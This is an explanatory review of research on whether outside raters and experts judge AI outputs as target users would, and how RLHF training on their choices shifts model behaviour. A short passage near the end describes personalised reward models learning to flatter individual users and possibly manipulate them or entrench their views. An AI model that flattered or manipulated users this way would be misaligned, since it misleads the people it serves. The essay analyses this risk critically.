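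Lenient raters can make a system look as good as a human. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim that machine translation had reached human parity. The claim rested on the judgments of bilingual crowdworkers, and the original researchers had said little about their linguistic expertise. At the field's main annual competition in 2019, some systems appeared to match or beat human translators. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that crowdworkers supplied two thirds of the judgments, and that fewer than half of those came from workers who had passed quality control. Machine-translation researchers supplied the rest, and no professional translators took part.

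Today's systems are far better, but raters' qualifications still make a large difference. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares the competition's usual annotators with two groups that had to meet stricter requirements.

| Annotators | Errors found per segment | Median time per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Competition's usual annotators | 0.65 | 34 seconds |
| Better-qualified annotators, same method | 3.34 | 2.5 minutes |
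| Better-qualified annotators, more detailed method | 4.66 | 6.3 minutes |

Using the same method, the better-qualified annotators found five times as many errors as the usual annotators but spent more than four times as long. They found about 1.4 errors per minute, compared with roughly 1.1 for the usual annotators, so most of the difference could come from care rather than skill. A developer might get much of the benefit by paying the usual annotators to slow down.

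Professionals seem to take longer than other evaluators, even with the same instructions. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), 35 professional translators and 82 assessors who were not required to have translation credentials received the same training materials for judging translations into Russian. The professionals took a median of 14 minutes per segment, compared with five for the assessors. The professionals may see more that needs checking, or they may be more thorough by habit.

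Laypeople can rank systems incorrectly when they miss a larger share of one system's errors than of another's. Suppose one system makes three obvious errors per page, and another makes one obvious error and five subtle ones. A layperson who sees only the obvious errors prefers the second system, while a translator who has to fix all of them prefers the first. If laypeople missed the same share of errors in every system, they would underestimate how many each system made but still rank the systems correctly.

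Crowdworkers can also disagree with experts about summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowdworkers' median scores with experts' on four criteria. On consistency, Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure read like kappa) was −0.35, which means the two groups disagreed more than chance would predict. On fluency, agreement with experts fell below zero even for the AI models that agreed well with them elsewhere. If the summaries are for the public, experts may be the ones judging fluency from outside the target population.

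Translators are also outsiders when they judge most translations, since most readers of translations are not translators. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) found that experts and lay readers agreed about literature. Professional translators strongly preferred human translations to Google Translate's, and so did writers and editors who could read only the English. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) tested a much more capable AI system on the intended audience, 15 avid readers who read between 12 and 120 books a year. They compared its translations of book excerpts, each about 8,000 words long, with the published human versions and still preferred the human ones.

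### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and laypeople have reached opposite verdicts on AI fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and graduates of leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style. Some of the trained writers had also written human excerpts, but nobody judged their own.

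The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, then

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

because the odds for one excerpt are the inverse of the odds for the other. The squaring makes preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of 0.13, for example, means that the trained writers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. The table converts the other results in the same way.

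| AI excerpt chosen for | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, AI given instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| Style, AI given instructions and examples | 29% | 51% |
| Writing quality, AI trained further on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Style, AI trained further on the author's books | 74% | 80% |

A publisher who tested the first kind of AI prose on general readers would have concluded that it was slightly better written than the human prose, but trained writers would have rejected it by nearly three to one. The trained writers were especially likely to reject excerpts that detection software identified as AI-written, and clichés explained part of that effect. General readers did not penalise those excerpts.

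Further training on an author's complete works removed most of the telltale signs. Both groups then preferred the AI's writing, general readers by a wider margin. The experts had objected to particular faults, and their objection mostly disappeared once those faults were gone.

It is unclear which group misjudged the first kind of prose. The excerpts imitated writers who include Nobel laureates, and people who buy such books may read more closely than the average Prolific worker but less technically than a graduate of a writing programme. General readers also agreed with each other about quality barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41 for the trained writers. Their 57% is therefore an average of very mixed tastes, and a publisher could not assume that it applies to a particular readership. Readers may also like a style in a 450-word excerpt that would tire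 them over a whole novel.

### A case where beginners and experts agreed

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' answers with ChatGPT 3.5's on 70 medication questions sent to a German hospital's drug information centre. Physicians had sent 68 of the questions and medical students had sent two, so the answers were for professionals. Three doctors with very different amounts of experience judged both sets of answers.

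| Evaluator | Years of experience | Preferred the physicians' answer | Found errors in ChatGPT's answer | Found errors in the physicians' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 | 69 of 70 | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Advanced | 4 | 68 of 70 | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Expert | 23 | 70 of 70 | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

All three evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases, even though ChatGPT's were more than twice as long. Evaluators evidently don't always prefer longer answers. ChatGPT had described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, an error that a doctor with only a year's experience would recognize.

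Even the beginner was a qualified doctor, probably typical of the people who send such questions, so the study does not show that laypeople would have done as well. The evaluators also recognised ChatGPT's answers almost every time, so a shared distrust of AI may have contributed to their agreement. Like the raters in the Reddit study, they were coauthors.

They agreed much less about errors. The expert found the most, with errors in 56% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 46% for the beginner and 33% for the doctor with four years' experience, so experience does not fully explain the differences. ChatGPT's answers were eight times as likely as the physicians' to contain an error by the beginner's count, and about three times as likely by the expert's. The hospital could have relied on any of the three to choose between ChatGPT and the physicians. But if it had wanted ChatGPT's error rate,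 to decide how closely a pharmacist should check its answers, the result would have depended on whom it asked.

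## Why do outsiders misjudge, and does asking them to imagine the user help?

Outsiders may misjudge an output because they already have the information it supplies, can't set aside what they know, or read text that the user would hear. They may also apply their own norms of style or a stereotype of the group, or make up a preference because the task requires one. These explanations call for different remedies, and each can be tested by experiment.

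### Knowing too much

A sighted rater who can see a photograph may not notice what its description leaves out, because she doesn't depend on the description. This is probably not the main problem, though. In the image study, sighted raters who got only the description agreed with blind and low-vision raters hardly any better, except on how well the image fitted the article.

Withholding information from people works only if they have not already learned it. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber asked traders to predict how other people had forecast companies' earnings. Traders who knew the true earnings shifted their predictions towards those figures, although they would have made more money by ignoring them. The researchers call this inability to ignore what one knows the curse of knowledge.

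Loewenstein, Moore and Weber later measured the size of the effect (*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, 2006). They showed 66 business students short clips in which two nearly identical pictures alternated. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow vanished from the second picture. Such changes are hard to spot but obvious once pointed out. The students guessed what percentage of their uninformed classmates would find the difference, and an accurate guess earned up to $10.

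The true figure was 20%. Students who did not have the answer guessed 30% on average, and students whose instructions revealed it guessed 58%. The 13 students who found a difference unaided guessed 63%, so knowing the answer inflated predictions whether students were told it or found it themselves. For the same reason, a fluent reader who has known the word "philatelist" for decades may overestimate how many people understand it.

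People often don't realise that knowledge can make their predictions worse. For one clip, students could give up 50 cents to learn the difference before guessing. Nineteen did, and none of them earned anything from their guess. In another experiment, 33 of 53 students chose to tie their pay to a predictor who knew the solution to a puzzle, even though predictors who didn't know it earned more on average. A developer who hires the most knowledgeable raters to judge what beginners will understand could be making the same mistake.

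In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the answers and estimated how many other people would know each one. They went through the questions three times. As they learned the answers, their estimates became less accurate on average, and they got worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. A rater with the same problem could rank texts in the wrong order, as well as overestimate how easy they all are.

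Tullis and Feder conclude that the students misjudged because they lacked good clues about other people, not because they relied too much on their own knowledge. Reducing that reliance did not make their estimates more accurate. Struggling with a question hints that others will struggle too, but people lose that hint once the answer comes easily. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the curse of knowledge depends on the problem, since a surprising trivia answer can remind people that few others know it.

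If the curse of knowledge explains outsiders' errors, outsiders who never had the information should predict users' ratings better than those who did. In the image study, knowing the specific photograph explained little of the disagreement, although years of seeing objects such as gazebos might explain more. To test this with simplified text, researchers could teach half of the raters a set of rare terms and then compare how well each half predicts which passages readers find hard.

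### Reading what the user hears

A sighted person who reads the script of an audio description cannot tell whether the narrator talks over the dialogue. If reading instead of listening causes the misjudgment, sighted people who listen to the description should agree with blind viewers more than those who read it. The *VideoA11y* studies had no group of sighted listeners, so they cannot test this.

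The five psychology experiments in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* tested the underlying idea on other material. People estimated a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures. Some watched the stranger's face, and others looked at the pictures instead. Those who looked at the pictures were substantially more accurate. Participants also underestimated how similarly people would react to the same situation.

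This is a good reason to give raters the output in the form that users get. Doing so should help most where the two groups react alike, for instance to narration that drowns out dialogue, but it could mislead where their reactions differ, as with fast speech.

### Style and stereotypes

If outsiders misjudge because of their norms of style, their disagreement with target users should depend on particular features of the output. Grammar is plausibly one such feature, because errors in simplified text seem to bother fluent readers more than weaker readers. If researchers corrected the errors and the two groups still disagreed as much, norms about grammar could not explain the disagreement.

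If stereotypes about a group influence raters, the raters should score the same output differently depending on whom they think it is for. A researcher could test this by telling half the raters that a text is for people with intellectual disabilities and the other half that it is for the general public. If both halves gave it the same scores, stereotypes would probably not be influencing them.

If the scores differed, the researcher would still need users' ratings to find out which half was closer, because stereotypes can be partly right. An outsider who assumed that blind people want long descriptions would have agreed with the BLV raters about photographs. But if he added background and explanation to a chart description, he would have included what most blind readers in the chart study did not want.

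### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some raters may have no view of the output. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to fill in the form. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread question. A genuine preference is a real attitude that tends to stay stable.

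One person scored the same chatbot greeting three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions do not apply to ratings in general, because the analysis included only people who had contradicted themselves.

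The study did not compare outsiders with users, so applying its findings to outsiders is a hypothesis. It seems plausible because a sighted person who has never used a screen reader has had little reason to form an opinion on how a table should sound. If the hypothesis is right, outsiders should contradict their earlier ratings more often than users do when both groups rate the same outputs again later.

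Even people who choose for themselves are not very consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people picked the answers they would prefer to receive, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same answer 68% of the time, and 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better". Researchers comparing users with outsiders would also have to motivate both groups equally. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that nobody pays or obliges chatbot users to be consistent when they choose between two answers, so careless users could look less consistent than paid outsiders.

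Outsiders without real preferences are most likely to reverse a comparison when they all base their choice on the same visible feature. Random answers alone would not reverse it. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A, and 60% of outsiders judge as users do. If the other 40% choose at random, A gets 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62% of the votes. If they all choose B because it has a tidier layout, A gets only 42% and loses.

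Removing inconsistent raters won't necessarily bring the remaining ratings closer to users' own judgments. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the users want emotional support. Removal can also change the results. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

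### Telling raters to answer as the user would

Researchers often try to help outside raters judge better by describing the user to them. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a person and chose which of two answers to a coding question would serve that person better. They were told not to judge correctness. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators saw a profile of a user's attributes and rated their preference between two answers in light of each attribute.

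In the emotion study introduced earlier, outsiders had a simpler version of this task, which was to judge what the author of a post had expressed. Agreement was low to fair, and demographic similarity helped only slightly. Li and colleagues report a median kappa of 0.28 for similar raters and 0.24 for dissimilar ones. For at least half of the posts compared, the majority vote of the dissimilar raters matched none of the author's emotions. In some of these cases there may have been no majority, because three raters each picked a different emotion.

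The outsiders did best when the posts' authors named their feelings, for example by writing "happy" or "thank you". They had few clues when someone introduced a pet dove and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. Li and colleagues suspected that some authors' labels were careless but kept them, so the outsiders did not cause all of the disagreement.

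In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers chatted with an AI system, either about an emotional experience or about a topic such as the piano, and then rated the conversation. For 96 of the conversations, three other people read the transcript and were asked to rate it as if they were the user.

| Correlation between users' and outsiders' ratings | Emotional conversations | Topic conversations |
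|---|---|---|
| How much the user liked the conversation | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| How closely the system's style matched the user's | −0.28 | 0.01 |

Only the 0.35 is statistically significant. In one conversation about taxes, the user rated the match in style 2 out of 5, while the outsiders' average rating was 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user had noticed the system's casual "huh" early on and felt obliged to adapt, while the outsiders may have paid more attention to the later part of the chat, when the two styles had become similar.

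The outsiders also disagreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.25 on every question. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single rater, the average of three raters can correlate with the users' ratings at no more than

√(3α / (1 + 2α))

This limit is 0.71 when alpha is 0.25 and 0.37 when alpha is 0.05, so random error could account for much of the low agreement. The study also had no outsiders who rated without the instruction, so it cannot show whether imagining the user helped, hurt or made no difference. The outsiders who had the instruction were still poor substitutes for users.

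In the topic conversations, asking outsiders a more factual question worked at least as well as asking them to imagine how much users liked the system. Outsiders' ratings of the system's consistency had a correlation of 0.47 with users' liking, compared with 0.35 for their guesses about that liking. With only 46 conversations, the difference could be due to chance.

Psychologists have run experiments with the missing control group, but on other tasks. In the 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), some people were told to take another person's perspective and others were not. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and predicting a partner's tastes. About two thirds of the people surveyed beforehand expected the instruction to improve accuracy. Overall, it reduced accuracy slightly, by 0.23 standard deviations. This means a randomly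 chosen person who received the instruction would do better than one who didn't about 44% of the time.

In the last experiment, people predicted their romantic partner's answers to 20 opinion questions. Those given no special instructions got 4.9 exactly right on average, and those told to imagine their partner's perspective got 4.0. That difference could be chance, but the guesses of the group told to imagine were significantly further from the truth on average. People who first asked their partner about all 20 questions got 8.6 right. Every group thought it had got between 12 and 15 right, so people's confidence did not reflect their accuracy.

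These couples had been together for ten years on average and probably shared many opinions, so relying on one's own view was a reasonable strategy. Eyal and colleagues note that when two people are known to disagree, relying less on one's own view will improve accuracy even without any new insight. This is the best argument for giving the instruction to sighted raters of chart descriptions, whose own preference for explanation would mislead them. But they would still need to know that blind readers value statistics in order to predict what those readers want.

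### Blindfolds and earplugs

Some designers try to gain that knowledge by simulating a disability. Silverman's *The Perils of Playing Blind* describes two experiments in which some students wore blindfolds for about half an hour while they poured water, sorted coins and found their way around a building. Others did the tasks without blindfolds, watched a video or heard a description.

After a brief simulation of blindness, 52% of the blindfolded students thought the average blind person was less able to live independently than the average sighted person, compared with 32% of the other students. The blindfolded students also thought blind people felt more fear, anger and confusion from day to day. Silverman explains that a brief simulation imitates the first moments of blindness, before a person has learned the skills that make everyday tasks manageable.

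A designer who has just spilled water while blindfolded might therefore choose slow narration and very simple menus, which an experienced blind user could find tedious. The experiments did not test this, since the students judged people's abilities rather than software.

Simulating a disability can increase sympathy. In a 1972 experiment that Silverman cites, students who had crossed their campus in a wheelchair were more likely to agree to help a disabled person four months later. But a designer can sympathize with users without knowing what they want. Ma and Mak (2022) note in *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs* that the evidence is mixed on whether such exercises reduce prejudice.

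Silverman recommends teaching sighted people non-visual skills and having them work with blind people as equals. Some mobility instructors already spend at least 400 hours in such training before their coursework. *Hearing Through the Patient's Ears* cites work suggesting that simulation can be effective when disabled people help design and deliver it. Silverman says the recommended alternatives have not yet been properly tested. Even if they work, few developers could give every crowdworker 400 hours of training.

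### Guidelines, training and feedback

A guideline can give raters information about users that they could not have imagined. For example, the guideline "Include the averages and leave out your interpretation" would give sighted raters of chart descriptions the main result of the chart study. But such knowledge may not carry over to other questions. In the experiment with couples, some people asked their partner about half of the 20 opinions, and their predictions improved only for those opinions.

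Guidelines can also repeat outsiders' mistakes, such as the belief that pronouns are too hard for readers of simplified German. To test a guideline, researchers would need to give it to a random half of the outsiders and compare both halves' judgments with those of users.

Feedback on how users perform may also help. Loewenstein and colleagues had 59 students choose repeatedly between sharing the earnings of a guesser who had known the difference between the two pictures and one who had not. From the third round on, they told the students after each choice what percentage of people had spotted the difference. The share who chose informed guessers fell from 32% in the third round to 19% in the sixth. The students had learned whose predictions to trust, but this does not show that their own predictions would have improved. Some still chose informed guessers at the end, although doing so cost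 ten cents each time and paid less on average.

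## What does training on outsiders' preferences do to a model?

Developers also train models on raters' choices, so a preference that outsiders share can affect what a model writes for people who don't share it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on preference pairs and then use its scores to train the main model.

Suppose an AI system can describe a photograph briefly or at length, and both descriptions are accurate. Blind and low-vision raters in the image study tended to prefer longer descriptions, so in this invented example target users choose the longer one 80% of the time and outsiders choose it 40% of the time. Target users make up 5% of the raters.

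### From choices to rewards

The longer version gets 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 80%, or 42%, of all the choices. The reward model has to turn this into a score for each version. It usually does so with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(longer version chosen) = e^r(long) / (e^r(long) + e^r(short))

Here r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(long) shows that only the difference between the rewards, d = r(long) − r(short), affects the probability:

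P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so d = ln(P / (1 − P))

For each comparison in training, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. If raters choose the longer version 42% of the time and the model gives that choice probability P, the average penalty is −0.42 ln P − 0.58 ln(1 − P), which is smallest when P = 0.42. The model then learns a reward difference between the longer and shorter versions of ln(0.42 / 0.58), or about −0.32. Training only on target users, who choose the longer version 80% of the time, would have produced a difference of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about +1.39.

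The reward model predicts its raters perfectly but ranks the two versions in the wrong order for the people who will use them. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would only make the −0.32 estimate more precise. If target users make up a share q of the raters, the longer version gets 40% + 40% × q of the choices, so it wins a majority only when q is above 25%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is normally hidden because developers combine everyone's choices anonymously. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. These customers prefer to read about topics other than Pell Grants, which help low-income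 students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

Every rater in that example is a user, but the sample is lopsided and the votes don't measure how much each person cares. Suppose 80% of students are well off and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants, and the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grants then raises the average benefit by 1.2 points but loses the vote four to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

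The learned ranking can also depend on which outputs the raters compare. With three or more outputs, it follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each output by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three descriptions, from best to worst, as short, medium, long, and the other 40% rank them as medium, long, short. If raters compare only the short and medium descriptions, the short one wins. If they also compare both with the long one, the medium description wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and all of its comparisons with the long one, an average of 70%. The short one wins 60% against each, so the medium description now gets the highest reward.

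### From rewards to outputs

A model trained only to maximize reward could produce strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the new model moves away from the original. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original's.

Suppose the original model writes the longer version half the time, and let p be the share of longer versions after training. Training tries to maximise

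p × d − β × [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

The maximum is where the slope is zero, which gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = d / β

With β = 0.1 and d = −0.32, the right-hand side is −3.2 and p is about 4%. The model therefore writes the shorter version 96% of the time, although raters chose it only 58% of the time, because dividing by 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. With β = 1, the model would have matched the raters and written the longer version 42% of the time.

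| Target users among raters | Choices for the longer version | Learned reward difference | Longer versions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 5% | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |
| 15% | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 35% | 54% | +0.16 | 83% |
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 | Over 99.9% |

Training on this pool makes the model worse for its target users. Before training, they got the version they preferred half the time. After training, they get it about 22% of the time, because the model nearly always writes the shorter version, which they prefer in only a fifth of cases.

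These figures are predictions from a formula. Real training usually stops before it reaches the maximum, and a real reward model scores many features besides length. Gao and colleagues trained models to simplify German text using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO has the same theoretical solution, so it does not avoid the problem. They also set β to 0.1.

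### When a reward model can learn two preferences

A reward model scores each output together with the request, so it can in principle reward long descriptions for some requests and short ones for others. To do this for blind users, its training data must include requests that indicate the user is blind, such as "Describe this photo for my screen reader", and blind people's choices between outputs for those requests.

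If blind raters judge all the screen-reader requests and outsiders judge the rest, the reward difference is +1.39 for the screen-reader requests and −0.41 for the others. If the developer assigns raters at random, only 5% of the choices on screen-reader requests come from target users. If the outsiders ignore the phrase, the reward difference is −0.32, as before. If they take it into account, they have to guess what a blind person wants, and the experiments on imagining another person's perspective suggest they may do this badly.

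Using blind raters isn't enough to solve the problem if blind and sighted users send the same request. Both may type "What's in this picture?", and the reward model can give each answer only one score. Users would have to reveal a disability to get suitable output, and some may not want to.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. The answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness half, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness half and 53% when it was trained on both. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that the data mixes different standards, but could not tell from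 it which standard belongs to the target users or whether a group is missing from the data.

### Who the raters are

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the raters behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Nearly nine in ten respondents had a university degree. The published survey results do not cover disability.

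In a pool of 40, the 5% in the example would be two people. In the Mechanical Turk survey described earlier, 2.3% of respondents had difficulty seeing even with glasses, or about one person in 40. For most of the InstructGPT comparisons, only one contractor judged the outputs, so even a pool with a few blind members would have had no blind rater for most requests.

The contractors tried to infer what each user wanted. The paper acknowledges that they may have misread users' intentions because "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts." It also concludes that the model learned the preferences of both the contractors and the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions.

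OpenAI chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes it as standard to screen raters for agreement with each other and with experts. Such screening removes careless raters but can also remove careful ones whose needs differ from the researchers'.

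Suppose a screening test has 20 comparisons and candidates must agree with the researchers on at least 15 to pass. Suppose also that outsiders agree with the researchers 80% of the time and target users 65% of the time. About 80% of the outsiders will pass, but only 25% of the target users will. If target users are 5% of the applicants, they will be 1.6% of the raters. The actual effect depends on how much researchers and users disagree, which OpenAI did not report for any disabled group.

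*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) surveyed 21 of its raters and found them more likely to be White and American. It recommends including members of the groups that a model will affect. Newer datasets make it easier to check whether developers have done this. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, lists several that record who the raters were. The Community Alignment Dataset contains preferences between chatbot answers in five languages and records each rater's country, age, gender and education. DICES, a dataset about chatbot safety, records gender, age, ethnicity and education. Neither dataset's entry in the survey mentions disability, so a developer could not use the listed details to identify blind people's choices.

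*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings of online content from members of the targeted group and from outsiders. Outsiders rated content targeting Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. The raters were judging harm to a group rather than output made for it, but the results suggest that a developer can't correct outsiders' ratings by shifting them all in the same direction.

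### Measured effects on models

InstructGPT's contractors preferred its outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. A second set of contractors, who had produced none of the training data and had not been screened, had similar preferences. OpenAI also split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the groups they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining group's with 69.6%. A reward model can therefore generalise well from some contractors to others, but all these people came from the same two vendors. The test does not measure how well it would predict the choices of blind users or children.

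InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, offering several answers when one was clearly right. OpenAI suspected that the model learned this from contractors who rewarded hedging because they had been instructed to value humility about uncertain claims.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested more directly whether the choice of raters changes a model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to gender-related prompts, and then trained seven language models on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers from each group. An AI judge scored the results. The models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives',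 and models trained on White people's ratings scored 4.6 points higher on it than those trained on Black people's.

This is good evidence that models pick up differences between groups of raters. It does not show that a model trained on outsiders' ratings serves users worse, because neither group in each pair was the intended audience and nobody asked the groups which model they preferred. The AI judge may also apply one group's standards. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so they might disagree with the judge that the model trained on their ratings was less emotionally aware.

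The method of combining ratings had a larger effect than the choice of raters. Training on the average rating for each answer reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, compared with 15.8 for the majority vote. Both methods give each answer a single label, so the amount of data probably does not explain the difference. A majority vote discards minority views, which would further weaken target users' influence in the example. If three raters judged every pair and the developer kept only the majority choice, the longer version would win 38% of pairs instead of 42%. After training, the model would write it less than 1% of the time.

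Raters' preferences may also fail to reach the final model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studied how raters prioritise conflicting principles, such as giving accurate medical information and keeping a patient calm. It found that reward models could closely reproduce the raters' priorities, but that RLHF may not be enough to transfer them to a language model. The formula for outputs may therefore overstate both the effect of outsiders' preferences and the benefit of replacing the outsiders with users.

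### Experts and people with intellectual disabilities

Gao and colleagues come closest to testing the example. They collected choices from 15 people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities and from four experts in text simplification. At least one member of each group judged each of the 3,009 pairs. The researchers then trained three language models on the users' choices and, separately, on the experts' choices.

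On new pairs, the models trained on experts' choices predicted the experts' preferences about 61% of the time, but those of the four most consistent users only about 50% of the time, which is chance. A developer who relied on the experts would have trained a model that learned something about the experts' preferences, but apparently not about the users'.

The users were also hard to predict because they often contradicted themselves. When individual users saw the same pair of texts again, their agreement with their earlier choices ranged from a kappa of −0.05 to 0.30, compared with 0.38 to 0.76 for the experts. The app arranged the texts at random, but users picked the one on the right 63% of the time, so some of their choices evidently had little to do with the text.

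A person's consistency limits how well any model can predict their choices. If repeated choices are independent and someone picks each option about equally often, the best possible accuracy is at most

(1 + √κ) / 2

where κ is the person's kappa. The four most consistent users had an average kappa of 0.17, which gives a limit of about 71%. Each kappa comes from only about 40 repeated pairs, so this is a rough figure, but it suggests that these four had some preferences for a model to learn. Models trained on their own choices predicted them 51%, 58% and 61% of the time, on part of a test set of about 300 pairs. Most of the other users had kappas close to zero, which would leave a model almost nothing to learn.

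In a final test, four people from each group compared outputs from before and after training on their own group's choices. On average, the experts chose the newly trained models' outputs 57% of the time and the users 44%. None of the three models trained on users' choices had a statistically significant advantage over its earlier version. Replacing outsiders with users did not improve these models, perhaps because the users' choices were too inconsistent. The arithmetic in the example assumes that target users have a stable 80% preference, which these users did not show.

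### Personalised reward models

A personalised reward model scores an output for a particular person and request. It could learn a reward difference of +1.39 for one reader and −0.41 for another, even if both made the same request. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers should move towards personalised models because a single reward serves an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

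Developers can build such a model by adding a personal adjustment to a shared reward, or by putting a user's past choices in the prompt instead of using a separate reward. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and classification tasks. Defenders of shared rewards argue that current models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea answers that overall satisfaction can hide poor service to a minority, as in the example, where the model pleases most raters but fails most target users.

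The most immediate objection is that each person supplies very little data. If a user prefers longer descriptions 80% of the time and makes five choices that depend only on length, there is about a 6% chance that most of those choices will favor shorter descriptions. If the model has to learn ten separate preferences from five choices each, the user has to make 50 comparisons, and the chance of getting at least one preference wrong is still about 45%.

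Gârbacea replies that models can start from what they have learned about other people and adapt from a few examples. This works best when similar people are already in the data. A system trained mainly on sighted people's choices would start with sighted people's preferences for a new blind user, who would have to correct them one by one.

Privacy is a harder problem for some of the groups that stand to gain the most. A record showing that someone prefers long image descriptions and dislikes references to colour could reveal that they are blind, even if they never said so. Gao and colleagues rejected individual profiles for people with intellectual disabilities because such profiles are considered unethical and are illegal in many jurisdictions. They trained on the group's combined choices instead, which protects individuals but assumes that members of the group share preferences.

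Personalisation could also encourage flattery. Suppose that, 60% of the time, a user picks the answer that agrees with them. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, a model trained on that user's choices would agree with them 98% of the time. A shared reward model can also learn to flatter, but a personal one can learn which flattery works on a particular person. Gârbacea also warns that such systems could manipulate people or entrench their current views.

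Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", in which models adapt their tone, length and level of expertise to the user but keep the same standards of accuracy and safety for everyone. This would work well for the photograph, because both descriptions are accurate and the reader loses little by choosing either. It is harder with a medical summary, where a shorter version may omit a warning about side effects, so the developer has to decide whether to treat length as a matter of style or safety.

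## Do automatic metrics and AI judges repeat the outsiders' judgments?

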